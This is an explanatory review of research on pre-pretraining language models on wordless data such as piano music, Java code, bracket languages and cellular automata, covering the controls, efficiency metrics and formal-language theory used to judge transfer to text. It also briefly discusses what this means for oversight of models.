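# What language models learn from music, code, formal languages and random patterns, and what it means for oversight

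## How two-stage training reveals what data teaches

Pre-pretraining is a short first phase of training in which a language model learns to predict data without words, such as piano music or nested brackets, before ordinary training on text. Engineers are interested in it because good text is finite, and pre-pretraining might help models learn more from the same amount. Researchers can also use it to study what models learn from data. Music and brackets contain no English words or facts, so if a model trained on them then learns English faster than a model that was not, something more abstract than vocabulary must have carried over. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) proposed using this kind of transfer to find out what structure a network can learn and reuse. They trained networks on piano performances and on Java code, then tested them on Spanish.

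### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which in text are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The tokens need not represent text. A piano piece can be written as a list of integers for notes, timings and pedal, and a model can learn to continue it the same way it learns to continue a sentence.

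The loss is the average penalty for a bad forecast:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A perplexity of 20, or a loss of about 3.0, means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The choice of measure affects how large a gain looks. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) put one earlier gain at about 0.6% in loss and about 2% in perplexity.

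Nearly all the models studied are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers per token. The rows then pass through a stack of alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers move information along the sequence. Each position computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to and including its own. The match scores are turned into weights that add up to one, which are used to take a weighted average of value vectors from those positions. Each attention layer runs many such lookups, called heads, in parallel. An MLP layer then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last of these layers, an output layer converts the result into probabilities over the vocabulary. The experimental design depends on the fact that the embedding table and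 output layer are tied to particular tokens, while the attention and MLP layers, which form the body of the network, are not.

### One experiment, step by step

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. Its data come from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a small random neural network updates step by step.

1. They give a transformer random starting weights.
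2. They train it to predict 164 million tokens of automaton data.
3. They discard the embedding and output layers and put fresh random ones in their place.
4. They train the whole network on text, for instance about 9 billion tokens of web pages.
5. They compare it with a from-scratch baseline, the same architecture trained on the same text from random weights.

The comparison measures how low the model's perplexity on unseen text ends up and how many tokens the model needs to match the baseline's final score.

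Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) explain the logic most clearly in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Both runs begin from the same random weights, θ₀. In one run, a first phase of training on brackets or automata turns θ₀ into new weights, θ_PPT, which replace θ₀ at the start of text training. The researchers also reset the optimizer's state and restart its learning-rate schedule, so that the two text runs "differ only in the initialization state". Any effect of the first phase must therefore come through the starting weights. That phase lasts only 500 training steps, compared with 10,000 on text in their standard setting.

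Step 3 is the embedding reset. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* that the reset is meant to prevent "spurious lexical transfer". Without it, token number 40 might stand for a piano note in the first phase and a common English word in the second, and the word would start with the embedding learned for the note. The reset erases all the learned embeddings, so whatever carries over must be in the rest of the network and cannot be vocabulary.

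Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had used a stricter version. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time, and after the first phase they froze the body and trained only the embeddings on Spanish. They also numbered each language's vocabulary separately, so "Chile" in English and "Chile" in Spanish were unrelated tokens. Because the frozen body learns nothing from Spanish, the test measures what it can already do. In the newer experiments the body keeps learning, so a gain is evidence of a better starting point, which is a weaker result than a skill the body already has.

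Studies differ in which weights they carry over to the second stage. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, whose results on brackets prompted much of the recent work, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) carry over every weight, including the embeddings. This is less of a concern with brackets because they have no word meanings for the embeddings to transfer. But part of a gain may still come from the embedding table, perhaps just from the size of its numbers.

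### Ruling out the dull explanations

A pre-pretrained model can beat its baseline for reasons unrelated to structure in the data, so a sound experiment needs a control for each of them.

Training first on random tokens tests whether any first phase would help as much as structured data. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained one set of networks on Spanish words drawn uniformly at random and another on words drawn at their natural frequencies, where a few words are very common and most are rare. After they retrained the embeddings on Spanish, the perplexities were 513.66 and 493.15, respectively. The uniform run shows how much the retrained embeddings achieve on their own, and the small improvement in the other run shows how little a network gains from word frequencies. If training on another source brings perplexity well below 493, the network must be learning something about how tokens relate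 to one another. Results from random controls have been less consistent with transformers. Hu and colleagues found that random strings left their models slightly worse off than no first phase at all (losses of 3.798 and 3.810, against 3.780), while Veitsman and colleagues saw a modest but steady improvement from random integers. Each study therefore needs its own random control.

Sequences of random tokens still don't contain the same combinations of tokens as the real data. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by shuffling the tokens within each sequence of its procedural data, which is generated by simple algorithms. Accuracy on small test tasks such as addition and sorting then fell back to the baseline. Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of short-range patterns. They fitted simple statistical models to the single brackets, adjacent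 pairs and runs of three in their data, then generated imitations that matched those patterns but did not follow the bracket rule. Every imitation did worse than the original, although those that copied longer runs came closer. So neither the tokens in a sequence nor their short-range patterns fully explain the benefit of the original data.

A model with a first phase has trained for more steps than its baseline, so the natural control is to give the baseline extra steps on text. Yamaguchi and colleagues added 500 steps of held-out text and found that average scores over ten benchmarks stayed within half a point of the baseline, which suggests that additional steps alone do little in their setting. Lee and colleagues gave one text control 1.6 billion tokens, about ten times the amount of automata data, and let it keep its trained embeddings, but the model trained first on automata still did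 better. In contrast, Veitsman and colleagues found that extra English Wikipedia text beat all their symbolic sources by a wide margin.

Researchers can easily put this control at a disadvantage by accident. Most studies stop and restart the optimizer between the control's two stages of text, as they do between brackets and text. Stern and colleagues found that the restart worsened the control's final loss, and they recommend training the control on one continuous schedule.

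The last suspicion is that some of the benefit comes from the scale of the weights. Training changes their typical size, and a network whose weights start at a convenient size is easier to train, regardless of what patterns it has learned. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, tested this by keeping only the mean and standard deviation of the trained weights. For example, if a trained 2-by-2 matrix holds −1, 2, 2 and 5, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 2.4, so they would fill a new matrix with random draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. This removes the learned arrangement but keeps the scale. Averaged over six tasks, these random weights recovered 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on text, while the intact weights from their best synthetic tasks recovered about two-thirds. Scale may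 therefore account for more than half of the benefit of those synthetic tasks.

Later versions of the test gave very different results. In a 400-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.83 from scratch, 17.77 with the statistics alone and 16.32 with the intact weights, so scale accounts for about 4% of the gain. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserved their values but not their positions, and accuracy dropped sharply. One plausible reason for the disagreement is that Wu and colleagues used a small model, of 60 million parameters, and fine-tuned it directly on tasks with as few as 2,700 examples, where an easy start matters more than it does over billions of tokens. The later controls show that the scale borrowed from a pre-pretrained model does not explain the gain. They do not show that the baseline had the best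 starting scale available, and the 2026 dispute over baselines is mainly about that.

### Additive and compute-matched comparisons

An additive comparison adds pre-pretraining to a fixed amount of text, while a compute-matched comparison fixes the total compute, so pre-pretraining leaves less for text. Stern and colleagues write the total as C, counted in arithmetic operations, and assign αC to the first phase and (1 − α)C to text. With α at 5% and C at 10¹⁸ operations, 5 × 10¹⁶ go to brackets or automata and 9.5 × 10¹⁷ to text. They count operations rather than tokens because a synthetic token takes less compute to process than a text token, since synthetic data use a small vocabulary and therefore a smaller output layer.

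Additive and compute-matched comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data, and both can be right. A first phase on brackets may teach a model something real and still be a worse use of compute than training on more text. An additive comparison with good controls is enough to show what data teaches, but anyone deciding how to train a model needs a compute-matched one.

Researchers often express the result as a saving. Suppose the baseline needs B steps of text to reach a certain loss, and a pre-pretrained model reaches it after x steps on brackets and y steps on text. Hu and colleagues define two quantities, which in this notation are:

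marginal rate of substitution = (B − y) / x

gain in token efficiency = 1 − (x + y) / B

In a hypothetical example, training for 500 steps on brackets and then 6,000 on text matches the result of 10,000 steps on text alone. The 500 bracket steps replace 4,000 text steps, so the marginal rate of substitution is 4,000 / 500 = 8, or eight text steps per bracket step. The gain in token efficiency is 1 − 6,500 / 10,000, or 35%. A negative rate means that the first phase did harm and the model needed more text to catch up.

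The rate is measured at one length of the first phase, so a rate of 8 at 500 steps does not mean that 1,000 steps on brackets would save 8,000 on text. Hu and colleagues found that too long a first phase makes things worse. Papers also report savings differently. Veitsman and colleagues define token efficiency as the share of tokens still needed, (x + y) / B, so the same example scores 65%, and a lower figure is better. Lee and colleagues report the inverse as a speed-up, which here is about 1.5 times.

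### Two tests beyond the loss

The loss averages over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with grammar or memory, so several studies add narrower tests. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, one pair contrasts "Only Bill would ever complain" with an ungrammatical version that starts with "Even" instead of "Only". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and random guessing would pass half the items.

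Verbatim retrieval tests whether a model can repeat a list from earlier in its context. In one item, Mary writes down the words "window, door, roof", has a cup of coffee after a meeting, and then reads her list again. A model that can retrieve the list should predict the three words easily the second time. The score is a loss, so lower is better. It is useful to keep the tests separate because a model can improve on one without improving on the other, and a lower overall loss does not guarantee improvement on either. Veitsman and colleagues found that training on several symbolic sources lowered loss but did not consistently improve performance on linguistic benchmarks.

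### Why oversight has a stake

People who oversee AI systems review training data, read a model's internals and test its behaviour. Early data could affect this work in three ways. It could change a model's abilities, such as repeating Mary's list. It could also change its representations, meaning how it encodes and moves information internally. Lee and colleagues found that their from-scratch model attended far back in its early layers and close by in its later ones, while the model that began on automata did the opposite, even after its training on text. Finally, early data could change a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave across situations, such as whether it is honest or defers to correction. The experiments described above measure abilities and, in places, representations, but not dispositions, and copying lists better does not make a model more or less honest. Most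 of the known evidence that data without words can shift dispositions comes from fine-tuning models that had already learned from text, so it does not necessarily apply to a brief first phase followed by billions of tokens of text.

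## Music and other signals without words

Research on music as training data for language models begins with Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, who used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common design for language before transformers replaced it. An LSTM carries forward a memory, a list of numbers that it updates with each token. Learned components called gates control how much of the old memory it erases, how much of the new token it writes in, and how much of the result it uses for the current prediction. Unlike a transformer, which can look up any earlier token in its window directly, an LSTM has only what is left in its memory, so it predicts well only if it has learned what to keep and for how long. The networks were frozen before the Spanish stage, so any such skill had to come from the first phase.

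### Piano, Java and paired integers

The piano data came from 172 hours of classical performances, written in a vocabulary of 310 tokens. The researchers removed the comments from the Java code so that no English sentences remained. They trained five networks on each source and measured perplexity on Spanish:

| First-phase data | Tokens | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, equal frequencies | 100 million | 514 |
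| Random words, natural frequencies | 100 million | 493 |
| Piano music | 23 million | 256 |
| Nested pairs of integers | 100 million | 171 |
| Crossing pairs of integers | 100 million | 170 |
| Java code | 9.5 million | 139 |
| Turkish | 100 million | 118 |
| English | 100 million | 85 |
| Spanish | 100 million | 52 |

A model trained on music has roughly half the perplexity on Spanish that a model trained on the random corpora has. In terms of loss, music closes about 29% of the gap between random words and Spanish itself, compared with 47% for the nested pairs and 56% for Java. Every human language tested, however distant from Spanish, did better than every source without words.

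In both artificial corpora, each integer appears twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. For the nested corpus, a program at each step either opens a new pair, with probability 0.4, or closes the most recent open one, as in 5 9 9 5. For the other corpus, it writes an integer at one position and again some distance later, whatever lies between, so pairs can cross, as in 5 9 5 9. The two corpora helped equally, which was surprising because only the nested one has recursion, the embedding of a structure inside another of the same kind. According to an influential view in linguistics, recursion is the core of the human capacity for language.

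Papadimitriou and Jurafsky concluded that the ability to "look back" at one relevant earlier token may be as useful to an LSTM as the ability to track a hierarchy. They did not conclude that the networks ignore hierarchy, since two networks can reach the same perplexity in different ways. The crossing corpus also contained some information about Spanish, because the researchers drew its distances from those between grammatically linked words in Spanish sentences. Later work on bracket languages addresses the separate question of whether nesting matters for transformers.

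It is harder to explain why music did worse than the integers. The music corpus was less than a quarter the size of the integer corpus, and the integers used a vocabulary as large as the Spanish one, with the same word frequencies. *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (Chiang and Lee, 2020) found that vocabulary size alone can make a large difference in transformers. Chiang and Lee trained models to fill in missing tokens and then fine-tuned them on eight English comprehension tasks. Models pre-trained on nested pairs with about 29,000 different tokens scored 0.66 on average, against 0.54 for models with no pre-training. With only 50 different tokens, the same grammar gave no benefit, and the score was again 0.54. Copying the 50 trained embeddings into the unused rows of the embedding table raised it to 0.62. Piano music, with 310 tokens, may have had a similar handicap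 in the LSTM experiment.

### Composed music against a simple program

In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained transformers on music and tested whether the music's quality matters. The study compared professional performances of classical piano pieces with music generated by a short computer program. Both were written in the same notation of 160 tokens, which uses four tokens per note, for its position in the bar, pitch, length and loudness.

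The program picks a scale and generates a motif of two to six notes. It then extends the piece to 4 to 16 bars by repeating the motif exactly (40% of the time), shifting it along the scale (20%), changing some of its notes (25%) or adding a new phrase (15%). The result has repetition and variation but no harmonic progression or long-range plan.

Nomura trained small transformers on 3,000, 12,000 or 36,000 chunks of music, each 257 tokens long, then gave them new embeddings and trained them on Wikipedia text. Over five runs of the text stage, the baseline, which was trained from scratch on the text, averaged a perplexity of 423.0. Models trained first on 12,000 chunks of real music averaged 373.2, and those trained first on 36,000 chunks of synthetic music averaged 371.5. Both averages are about 12% lower than the baseline, and the difference between them is not significant.

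Nomura concludes that real music is more efficient because it had the same effect with a third of the data, but the evidence is thin. In single runs with equal amounts of music, real music was clearly ahead at 12,000 chunks (366.7 against 383.9), but the program's music was slightly ahead at 3,000 and 36,000. Each condition also used only one trained music model. The evidence is stronger that a few rules about motifs can prepare a very small model for prose about as well as the classical piano repertoire.

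The best amount of music depended on the size of the model. The table gives perplexity on text after three passes, with parameter counts that leave out the embeddings for text:

| Parameters | Baseline | 12,000 chunks of real music | 36,000 chunks of real music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 418.9 | 364.3 | 375.4 |
| 130,000 | 263.3 | 222.2 | 215.0 |
| 400,000 | 167.2 | 149.1 | 140.0 |

Tripling the amount of music made the smallest model about 3% worse, the middle one 3% better and the largest 6% better. Nomura suggests this is because a small network can learn only a limited amount of structure. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single run, and even the largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than an ordinary small language model.

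### What the poetry stage adds

In the full sequence, Nomura put a stage of English poetry between the music and the prose. This lowered perplexity to 349.0, a 17.5% improvement over the baseline, compared with 11.8% for real music alone. Nomura says music improves the body of the network and poetry improves the embeddings.

The first half of that claim is true by construction, because only the body of the network carries over from the music stage. (Nomura kept both the attention and MLP weights, although Lee and colleagues had found with automata that attention accounted for most of the transfer and that keeping the MLP weights could do harm.) The second half is a reasonable guess. After one pass over the prose, the models with a poetry stage had a perplexity of 416, against 513 after music alone and 694 for the baseline, as expected if their embeddings already suited English. At the smallest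 size, the embedding table for text holds about 800,000 numbers, about 24 times as many as the rest of the model, so better embeddings could help a lot. But the poetry stage trained the whole network, and no run isolated its effect on the embeddings.

A bigger gap in the design is that Nomura never trained a model on poetry and then prose, without music. Poetry is English text, so the extra gain may come simply from training on more English.

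This also weakens the study's strongest claim, that the advantage of music is "irreducible". Nomura trained the 400,000-parameter models until each further pass over the text improved perplexity by less than 2.5%. The full sequence finished at 113.0 and the baseline at 119.7, an average gap of 5.5%, and the full sequence had lower perplexity in all five runs. But the full-sequence models had trained on poetry as well as music, so the gap can't be attributed to music. A baseline still improving by 2% per pass could also close much of a 5.5% gap in a few more passes.

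A control with more training on text supports the same conclusion. The smallest baseline reached 367.3 when Nomura gave it five passes over the prose instead of three, which is worse than the full sequence but slightly better than music alone. Nomura describes this control as compute-matched, but the count of training steps includes only poetry and prose. The omitted music stage could run for up to 200 passes, though each step took little compute because the music vocabulary is small.

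### Music, grammars, automata and proteins compared

Veitsman and colleagues compared music with other sources in a model of more usual size, a 12-layer transformer built like the small version of GPT-2. Their first-stage data were:

- **Music:** 32,522 piano pieces, written as note starts, note ends, pedal changes and time steps of ten milliseconds.
- **Probabilistic grammars:** sequences from 2,664 rewriting rules, such as "a sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. The researchers estimated the rules from parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences and put arbitrary integers in place of the words. One version used equal word frequencies and the other natural ones.
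- **Cellular automata:** rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. One version had 16 possible states and the other had 256, with noisier behaviour.
- **Proteins:** chains of amino acids, with one token for each.
- **Random integers:** a control with no structure.

They then trained every model on equal parts of English, Dutch and Mandarin Chinese from BabyLM, a research challenge about learning language from limited text. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

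Music, both grammars and the 16-state automata lowered the loss most. The curves for music and the two grammars almost coincide, even though the grammar rules came from English sentences and a third of the later text was English. If the benefit came mainly from learning the typical order of English phrases, the grammars should have lowered the loss more than music did. The match between the two grammars also suggests, as the random corpora did in 2020, that word frequencies contribute little.

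The 256-state automata gave an early lead that had vanished by 220 million tokens of text. Proteins helped only about as much as random integers. Chiang and Lee had found a similarly small benefit. Their transformers averaged 0.55 after a first phase on amino acids, 0.54 with no first phase and 0.58 after random tokens. Correcting for the small number of amino acids made no difference. Proteins have structure, but a model that predicts one amino acid at a time may learn very little of it.

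Models trained on the best sources reached the baseline's final loss with about 60% of its tokens, counting both stages. This saving sounds larger than the improvement in loss because loss curves flatten towards the end, so a small difference in loss there corresponds to a lot of text. Veitsman and colleagues warn that the figure depends heavily on where they stop the comparison, and prefer to compare the areas under the loss curves.

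Even the best of these sources was far behind the English Wikipedia control, although the researchers had reset the embeddings and English was only one of the three languages that followed.

Knowledge of English may explain only part of that lead. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) also reset everything tied to particular tokens and then trained models on English. After 10 million words, a first stage on English had lowered perplexity by up to 45%, Turkish by up to 37%, German by up to 35%, and crossing brackets by 11%. The researchers traced most of the English advantage to an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The baseline model eventually develops its own induction circuit, and after 300 million words the advantage of English had fallen to about 1%. The study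 did not test music, so it isn't clear whether training on music produces the same circuit more slowly or teaches the model something else.

### Lower loss without better test scores

Veitsman and colleagues also tested the models on benchmarks in all three languages, including tests of grammar, reading comprehension and factual knowledge. English Wikipedia raised scores by 1.2 percentage points on tests without fine-tuning, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.9. The interval included zero for every symbolic source. The 16-state automata came closest, with gains of 0.4 points without fine-tuning and 0.7 with it.

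They expected the clearest gains on syntax, since music and grammars both have hierarchical structure, but no source improved on the baseline by more than two points there either. A final model trained first on a mixture of music, grammar and automata did not do much better, despite extensive tuning.

The benchmarks may be too coarse to detect such small differences. Alternatively, music may mostly help with predictions that have little to do with grammar, such as predicting a name that has already appeared in the text. The average loss cannot show which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to describe the gain from music as better grammar.

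### How far the weights move

To see what the first stage does inside the model, Veitsman and colleagues measured how far the attention weights move during each stage of training. For a weight matrix W, the relative weight shift is:

δ = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

The double bars stand for the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a matrix of size 10 changes by an amount of size 3.4, the shift is 0.34. The researchers averaged the shift over the four attention matrices in each layer, which produce the queries, keys, values and output.

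During language training, the weights of models first trained on music, grammars or 16-state automata shifted by about 0.34, less than in the baseline. Across sources, smaller shifts went with lower loss relative to the baseline (r = 0.96). The researchers interpret this to mean that a good first stage leaves the weights closer to where they end up after language training.

A large change to the weights in the first stage does not always reduce how much language training must change them. Training on the 256-state automata moved the weights a long way, but language training then had to move them as far as it would have moved random weights. Training on proteins or random integers hardly moved the weights, which suggests those data contained little for the model to learn.

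The correlation is striking but comes from only a handful of sources, with English Wikipedia at the extreme end on both measures. The formula for weight shift also divides by the size of the weights at the start of the stage. If the first stage has made a matrix grow from size 10 to size 12, the same change of 3.4 counts as 0.28 instead of 0.34. Growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 256-state automata changed the weights a lot without lowering the later shift, but the study does not separate the effect of growth from a real reduction in how far the weights move. Weight shift also measures only distance, so someone trying to understand a model would still need to find out which attention heads had survived from the music stage and what they do on text.

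### What music could share with language

Music and language both repeat things with variation, link elements that are far apart, and group small units into larger ones. Any of these could explain the transfer, and the experiments only partly separate them.

The best evidence that music and text share long-range structure comes from statistics. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured the mutual information between symbols at different distances:

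I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability of finding symbol a at one position and symbol b a given distance later. The sum is zero if knowing one symbol doesn't help in guessing the other. When each symbol depends only on the one before it, mutual information typically falls exponentially with distance. In a Bach partita, and in English and French text, it falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the distance. For example, increasing the distance from 6 symbols to 60 would divide it by about 8,000 under one exponential law but by only 10 under a simple power law. A model of either music or text therefore gains from using distant tokens. The same is true of the human genome, so this property is not unique to human communication.

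Long-range links in Bach do not show that music has anything like the syntax of a sentence. Lin and Tegmark also showed that hierarchical grammars can produce the slow decline, but inferring hierarchy from the decline relies on further assumptions. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, checked those assumptions on parsed English and Japanese sentences and found that they fail. For example, one assumption is that sentence trees are balanced, but real ones lean heavily to one side.

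Researchers who study human listeners disagree about whether music has nested structure like that of sentences. Heffner and Slevc (2015), in *Prosodic Structure as a Parallel to Musical Structure*, argue that people often ignore the large-scale form of a piece. Listeners asked to put the parts of a minuet in order, for instance, often broke its usual structure. Heffner and Slevc think music is at least as close to prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, which groups syllables into words and phrases but does not embed a unit inside another of the same kind. If so, music may have less to offer a text model, because writing records little prosody. But a network might still learn patterns that listeners overlook.

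The transformers in these experiments could not have learned large-scale musical form, because they saw only a short passage at a time. Whatever transferred must have come from patterns within such passages. Nomura lists the return of a theme at the end of a piece as a parallel to long-range links in language, but Nomura's models saw 256 tokens at a time, which is at most 64 notes. The models of Veitsman and colleagues saw 512 tokens, or about 100 notes. Nomura also reports that a model gave 89.5% of its attention to tokens more than eight positions back, as a sign that it specialized in long-range links. This is weak evidence, because a model that spread its attention evenly over the same window would average about 85%.

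Repetition with variation is the best-supported explanation for the gain, since Nomura's program produced little else and still matched real music. But its output also had a steady bar structure, a fixed scale and a strict order of token types, any of which might have helped. A direct test would be to run the same program with new phrases in place of the repeats and measure how much of the 12% gain remains.

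## Brackets and grammars: nested and crossing dependencies

Music combines several kinds of structure, so it is hard to tell which of them helps a model with text. Formal languages avoid this problem because researchers choose the structure themselves. A formal language is a set of strings that obey an exact rule, such as the rule that every opening bracket must have a closing one. Recent work on pre-pretraining has concentrated on four of them:

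| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | One type of bracket, correctly nested | ((())) |
| k-Dyck | k types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent open one | ([{}]) |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | k types of bracket, and every bracket closes, but pairs of different types may cross | ([{])} |
| ww | Any string followed by an exact copy of itself | 123123 |

A model learns different things from predicting k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck. Suppose it has read "( [ (" and the program that writes the data opens or closes a bracket with equal probability. In k-Dyck, only the most recently opened bracket can close next, so ")" has a probability of 0.5. In k-Shuffle Dyck, either type can close, so ")" and "]" each have a probability of 0.25. To predict k-Dyck well, the model must remember the order of the open brackets, but for k-Shuffle Dyck it only needs to count how many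 of each type are open.

Natural languages contain both nested and crossing dependencies. In "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired", the subject and verb "the dog bit" sit between the subject "the man" and its verb "hired". Swiss German has sentences that list several nouns and then their verbs in the same order, so the links between nouns and verbs cross.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

Linguists classify formal languages with the Chomsky hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky developed in the 1950s. It has several levels, and a program needs a more powerful kind of memory to check strings at each higher level:

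- **Regular languages** need only a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is. An example is "AB repeated any number of times".
- **Context-free languages** may need a stack, a pile from which the program can remove only the top item. 1-Dyck and k-Dyck are context-free. A program for k-Dyck puts each opening bracket on the pile and checks each closing bracket against the top one.
- **Context-sensitive languages** may need memory that grows with the string and that the program can read in any order. The copy language ww belongs here, and so does k-Shuffle Dyck with two or more types. In "([)]", for example, the round bracket closes while the square one is on top of the pile, so a single stack is not enough.

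Each level includes the ones before it. Context-free rules can describe most natural-language syntax, and only a few constructions, such as the Swiss German one, need more powerful rules.

The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to what is difficult for transformers. Strings with an even number of a's form a regular language, the simplest class in the hierarchy, because a program can recognize them by remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. But this language falls outside the class of problems that theorists expect transformers to learn reliably. Researchers therefore need a second classification, based on what transformers can compute.

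### What a transformer can count

Two formal systems bound what transformers can compute. FO(M), first-order logic with majority, is an upper bound, because an FO(M) program can reproduce any transformer's decisions about which strings belong to a language. C-RASP is a lower bound, since Yang and Chiang, who introduced it in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), showed how to turn any C-RASP program into a transformer. Both systems work mainly by counting the positions in a string that meet some condition.

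A C-RASP program for 1-Dyck first computes a depth at each position i:

depth(i) = (number of "(" up to i) − (number of ")" up to i)

It accepts the string if the final depth is zero and no position has a negative depth. For the string "(())()", the calculation is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

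The program accepts this string. The string "())(" has depths of 1, 0, −1 and 0. It also ends at zero, but the program rejects it because the depth at the third position is negative, which means that closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

An attention head can do much the same calculation. If it gives equal weight to every position so far, and the values are +1 for "(" and −1 for ")", its output is the depth divided by the number of positions. This output is negative exactly when the depth is negative, so a later layer can check whether the depth was negative at any position.

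To recognise k-Shuffle Dyck, a C-RASP program repeats the calculation for each type of bracket. This doesn't work for k-Dyck, because the string "([)]" passes the test for both types but breaks the nesting rule. A program for k-Dyck has to link each closing bracket to a particular opening bracket, which means comparing two positions. FO(M) allows such comparisons in general, but C-RASP does not.

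Hu and colleagues prove that k-Dyck is outside C-RASP by considering two people who check a string together. One reads the first half and sends a message to the other, who checks the second half. For any language in C-RASP, the length of the message needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. If the first half is 100 opening brackets of two types, the message for 2-Shuffle Dyck only has to give the number of round brackets, which takes 7 bits, while the message for 2-Dyck has to give the order of all the brackets, which takes 100 bits. The copy language is also outside C-RASP, because the message must contain the whole first half.

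C-RASP matters for learning because it is linked to length generalization, the ability to handle strings longer than those in the training data. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) that an idealized learner will eventually generalize to longer strings in any C-RASP language. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what ordinary transformers can do. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive theory of length generalization available, but points out that no general procedure can calculate how long the training strings must be for the guarantee to hold. The theory may therefore not apply to a short training run.

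Both classifications also describe rules rather than data. Hu and colleagues' generator for k-Shuffle Dyck allows at most 16 open brackets at once. A program could check such strings with a fixed amount of memory, so the capped language is technically regular.

### Early comparisons of nesting and crossing

In the 2020 LSTM experiment, nested and crossing pairs of integers helped equally. Three later studies repeated the comparison with transformers and reached different conclusions.

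In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) used the method of their 2020 study to pre-train models on sequences where every integer appears twice, then tested them on six English comprehension tasks. Models without pre-training scored 61.6 on average. Pre-training on pairs in any order raised the average by 14.5 points, nested pairs by 12.0, and Kannada, a language of southern India, by 14.7. The gain was only 7.2 points when matching integers were always adjacent, so training on longer links helped.

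Chiang and Lee concluded that skill with hierarchy may not be critical for transfer. Their results suggest that nesting adds little, but not that it does worse than free pairing. The gap between the two comes entirely from one task, rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. On the other five tasks, the average gain was 5.7 points with free pairing and 5.8 with nesting.

Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, suspected that earlier studies had missed the value of nesting because they used the same integer for both members of a pair. Linked words in a sentence usually differ, like "I" and "am", so they used different tokens for opening and closing. As in the 2020 experiment, they trained only the embeddings in the second phase, this time on English. With different tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 160.6 after training on nested pairs and 175.7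 after training on freely ordered ones. With identical tokens, nested pairs gave the worse result, 212.4 compared with 191.9.

They suggest that the model transfers something simpler than grammar. It may learn to use tokens at particular nearby positions as evidence about the current one, which would be useful in any language, for example in recognising a noun because it follows "the".

In contrast, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, found that training on crossing brackets helped models learn language more than training on nested ones. They trained models the size of the small GPT-2 on a billion tokens of brackets of 250 types, and then on English, Japanese or Basque Wikipedia. In all three languages, crossing brackets gave the lowest perplexity, followed by nested brackets, blocks of ten random tokens repeated once, and random tokens. The distances between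 paired brackets had the same distribution in the crossing and nested data, so longer links cannot explain the result.

They also tested nested data in which some opening brackets ignored the nesting rule. Perplexity fell by an average of 5 points when 1% of them did, and by 9 when 10% did. This suggests that strict nesting makes the data less useful for training, perhaps because the model never has to look past the most recent open bracket. But the study measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show whether the models learned grammar faster or improved at something else.

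*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) used thousands of formal languages instead of one. Its method, meta-learning, trains a copy of an LSTM on a few strings from one language and tests it on others from the same language. It then adjusts the original network so that the next copy learns faster. The resulting network needed about a tenth as many examples of a new formal language as an ordinary network did. On 8.5 million words of English that parents spoke to their children, the improvement was tiny, with a perplexity of 19.67 against 19.75. The network did better on sentences with several levels of recursion, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

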